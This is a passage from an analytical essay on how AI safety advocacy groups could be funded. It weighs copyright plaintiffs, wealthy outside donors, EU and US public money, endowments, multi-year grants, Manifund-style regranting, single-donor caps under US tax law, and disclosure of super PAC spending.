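Publishers and entertainers have money and a direct grievance. The New York Times Company spent $10.8 million in 2024 on lawsuits over generative AI, almost a third of the estimated $34 million in advocacy grants that Coefficient made in 2025. New cases keep coming, including one in December 2025 in which the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, accusing them of training their models on pirated books (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*, 2025).

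These plaintiffs mostly want to be paid. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle an earlier claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The settlement was a large victory for authors but did not limit what Anthropic's next models could do. The Times licensed its articles to Amazon for use in AI the same year. If an advocacy group relied on publishers for money, its budget could shrink as they signed such deals, even if every other problem with AI remained.

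Rich people from other industries are a closer substitute for the current donors. Frank McCourt, who made his money in property and construction, has promised $500 million to Project Liberty, which develops technology to give people control of their online data. At $34 million a year, the same sum would cover Coefficient's narrow advocacy grants for almost 15 years.

McCourt also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose plans include policy work and an alternative architecture for AI systems. The architecture fits closely with what Project Liberty already builds. A fortune from property removes the worry that the funder holds AI shares, but the funder still chooses the cause, and McCourt favours solutions that his own organisation develops.

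### Public money

European governments already pay some campaign groups' running costs. The EU's LIFE programme gives about 30 environmental groups a total of roughly €15 million a year in operating grants, or around €500,000 each, which they can spend on salaries and rent. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations that lobbied on the EU's AI Act, has long received an operating grant from a different programme. A similar fund for AI could pay for advocacy on behalf of people who have few other funders, such as patients and welfare claimants.

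The environmental grants also show a risk of public funding. Centre-right members of the European Parliament objected that the European Commission was paying groups to lobby for its own green policies. In 2024 the Commission told grantees to stop using the money for some kinds of lobbying, and in April 2025 it acknowledged that some of the work plans it had financed included "undue lobbying". Groups that had hired staff with these grants had to worry whether their ordinary work was still allowed.

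Public money is even less promising in the United States, where federal rules generally bar grantees from spending it on lobbying. An administration that wants fast AI development would also have little reason to pay its critics, and Public Citizen refuses government money. Public funds could still pay for research and independent testing, which would free private donors to spend more on advocacy.

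### Endowments and longer grants

If the present donors will remain the main payers for some years, they could still give up some of their control. The most complete way is an endowment, which a group invests so that it can live on the returns. A group that spends $5 million a year would need:

- $5 million ÷ 0.05 = $100 million at a 5% payout
- $5 million ÷ 0.04 = $125 million at a 4% payout

The $1 billion expected from Coefficient for AI safety in 2026 could endow eight such groups at a 4% annual payout, but that would leave nothing for other work. Most endowments are much smaller. Public Citizen Foundation's, at about $1 million, paid out $40,000 in a year, or 4%, which would not cover one lawyer's salary.

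The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the main AI advocacy group to have tried an endowment, became independent even of its donor Vitalik Buterin. But an endowment is a poor choice for a donor who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out. After five years, a group with a $125 million endowment would have spent $25 million and still have $125 million invested.

A fund designed to run out is a reasonable compromise. If it earns 4% a year, about $41 million is enough to pay out $5 million a year for ten years. That would fund a group through several elections and at least one fall in AI shares, provided the money was invested elsewhere.

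Multi-year general support is even cheaper. Coefficient has made two- and three-year grants, but the largest have gone to research organisations. Geoffrey Irving signed the statement against Anthropic when Resolution already had its grant, which is the one encouraging sign about independence. SFF still decides much of its advocacy funding round by round, so a three-year promise would help its grantees more than a slightly larger one-year grant.

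### Regranting

Donors can also let other people choose what to fund. SFF's panels do this in part, although Jaan Tallinn makes the final decision. Manifund goes further with its regranting program, which has run every year since 2023. It gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they find themselves. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund hopes to raise $5 million for 2026, with starting budgets of $200,000 for 15 experienced regrantors and $50,000 for 20 others.

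Manifund says that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good projects that others have missed. Its best example is Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that a stake bought with that money would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total.

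This is good evidence that regrantors can find promising researchers early. It is weaker evidence that they reduce a large donor's influence, because Manifund measures their success by a later grant from Coefficient. Regrantors judged this way have a reason to pick projects that Coefficient will like. None of the successes Manifund describes in detail is a group that campaigns for laws, and Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. For advocacy, a donor would do better to choose regrantors who have no ties to those companies and give up the power to veto their grants.

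### Caps and disclosure

Capping the share of a group's income that one donor may supply can do the group a lot of damage. For example, a group might spend $3 million a year and get $2.4 million of it from one donor. If the cap is half and the group can't raise more elsewhere, the donor has to cut its gift to $600,000, to match the $600,000 from other sources. The group's budget falls to $1.2 million. To keep its full budget, it would have to raise another $900,000 from other donors.

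US tax law already contains a mild cap. To qualify as a public charity, a group normally needs at least a third of its support from the public over five years, and gifts from one person or private foundation count toward that third only up to 2% of the group's total support. If the group above received $15 million in that time, only $300,000 of its main donor's $12 million would count. But money from a donor-advised fund generally counts in full, so a donor who gives through one can pay for nearly everything without endangering the group's status.

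SFF's matching pledges are a gentler way to get the same result, because a group that fails to find new supporters still keeps the rest of its grant. Phasing in a cap over several years and paying for a fundraiser in the meantime would be better still.

Disclosure costs much less than any of these and takes no money away from anyone. Weiss-Blatt and others could trace the field's funding only because SFF publishes its recommendations and Coefficient publishes many of its grants. The worst gap is in election money, where the public can trace only the part of Guardrails' $11.7 million that went to its super PAC.

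Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Transformer is published by the Tarbell Center, which gets nearly all its money from Coefficient and Tallinn. Transformer still criticised a group on the AI safety side, and its readers could look up who paid for the article.
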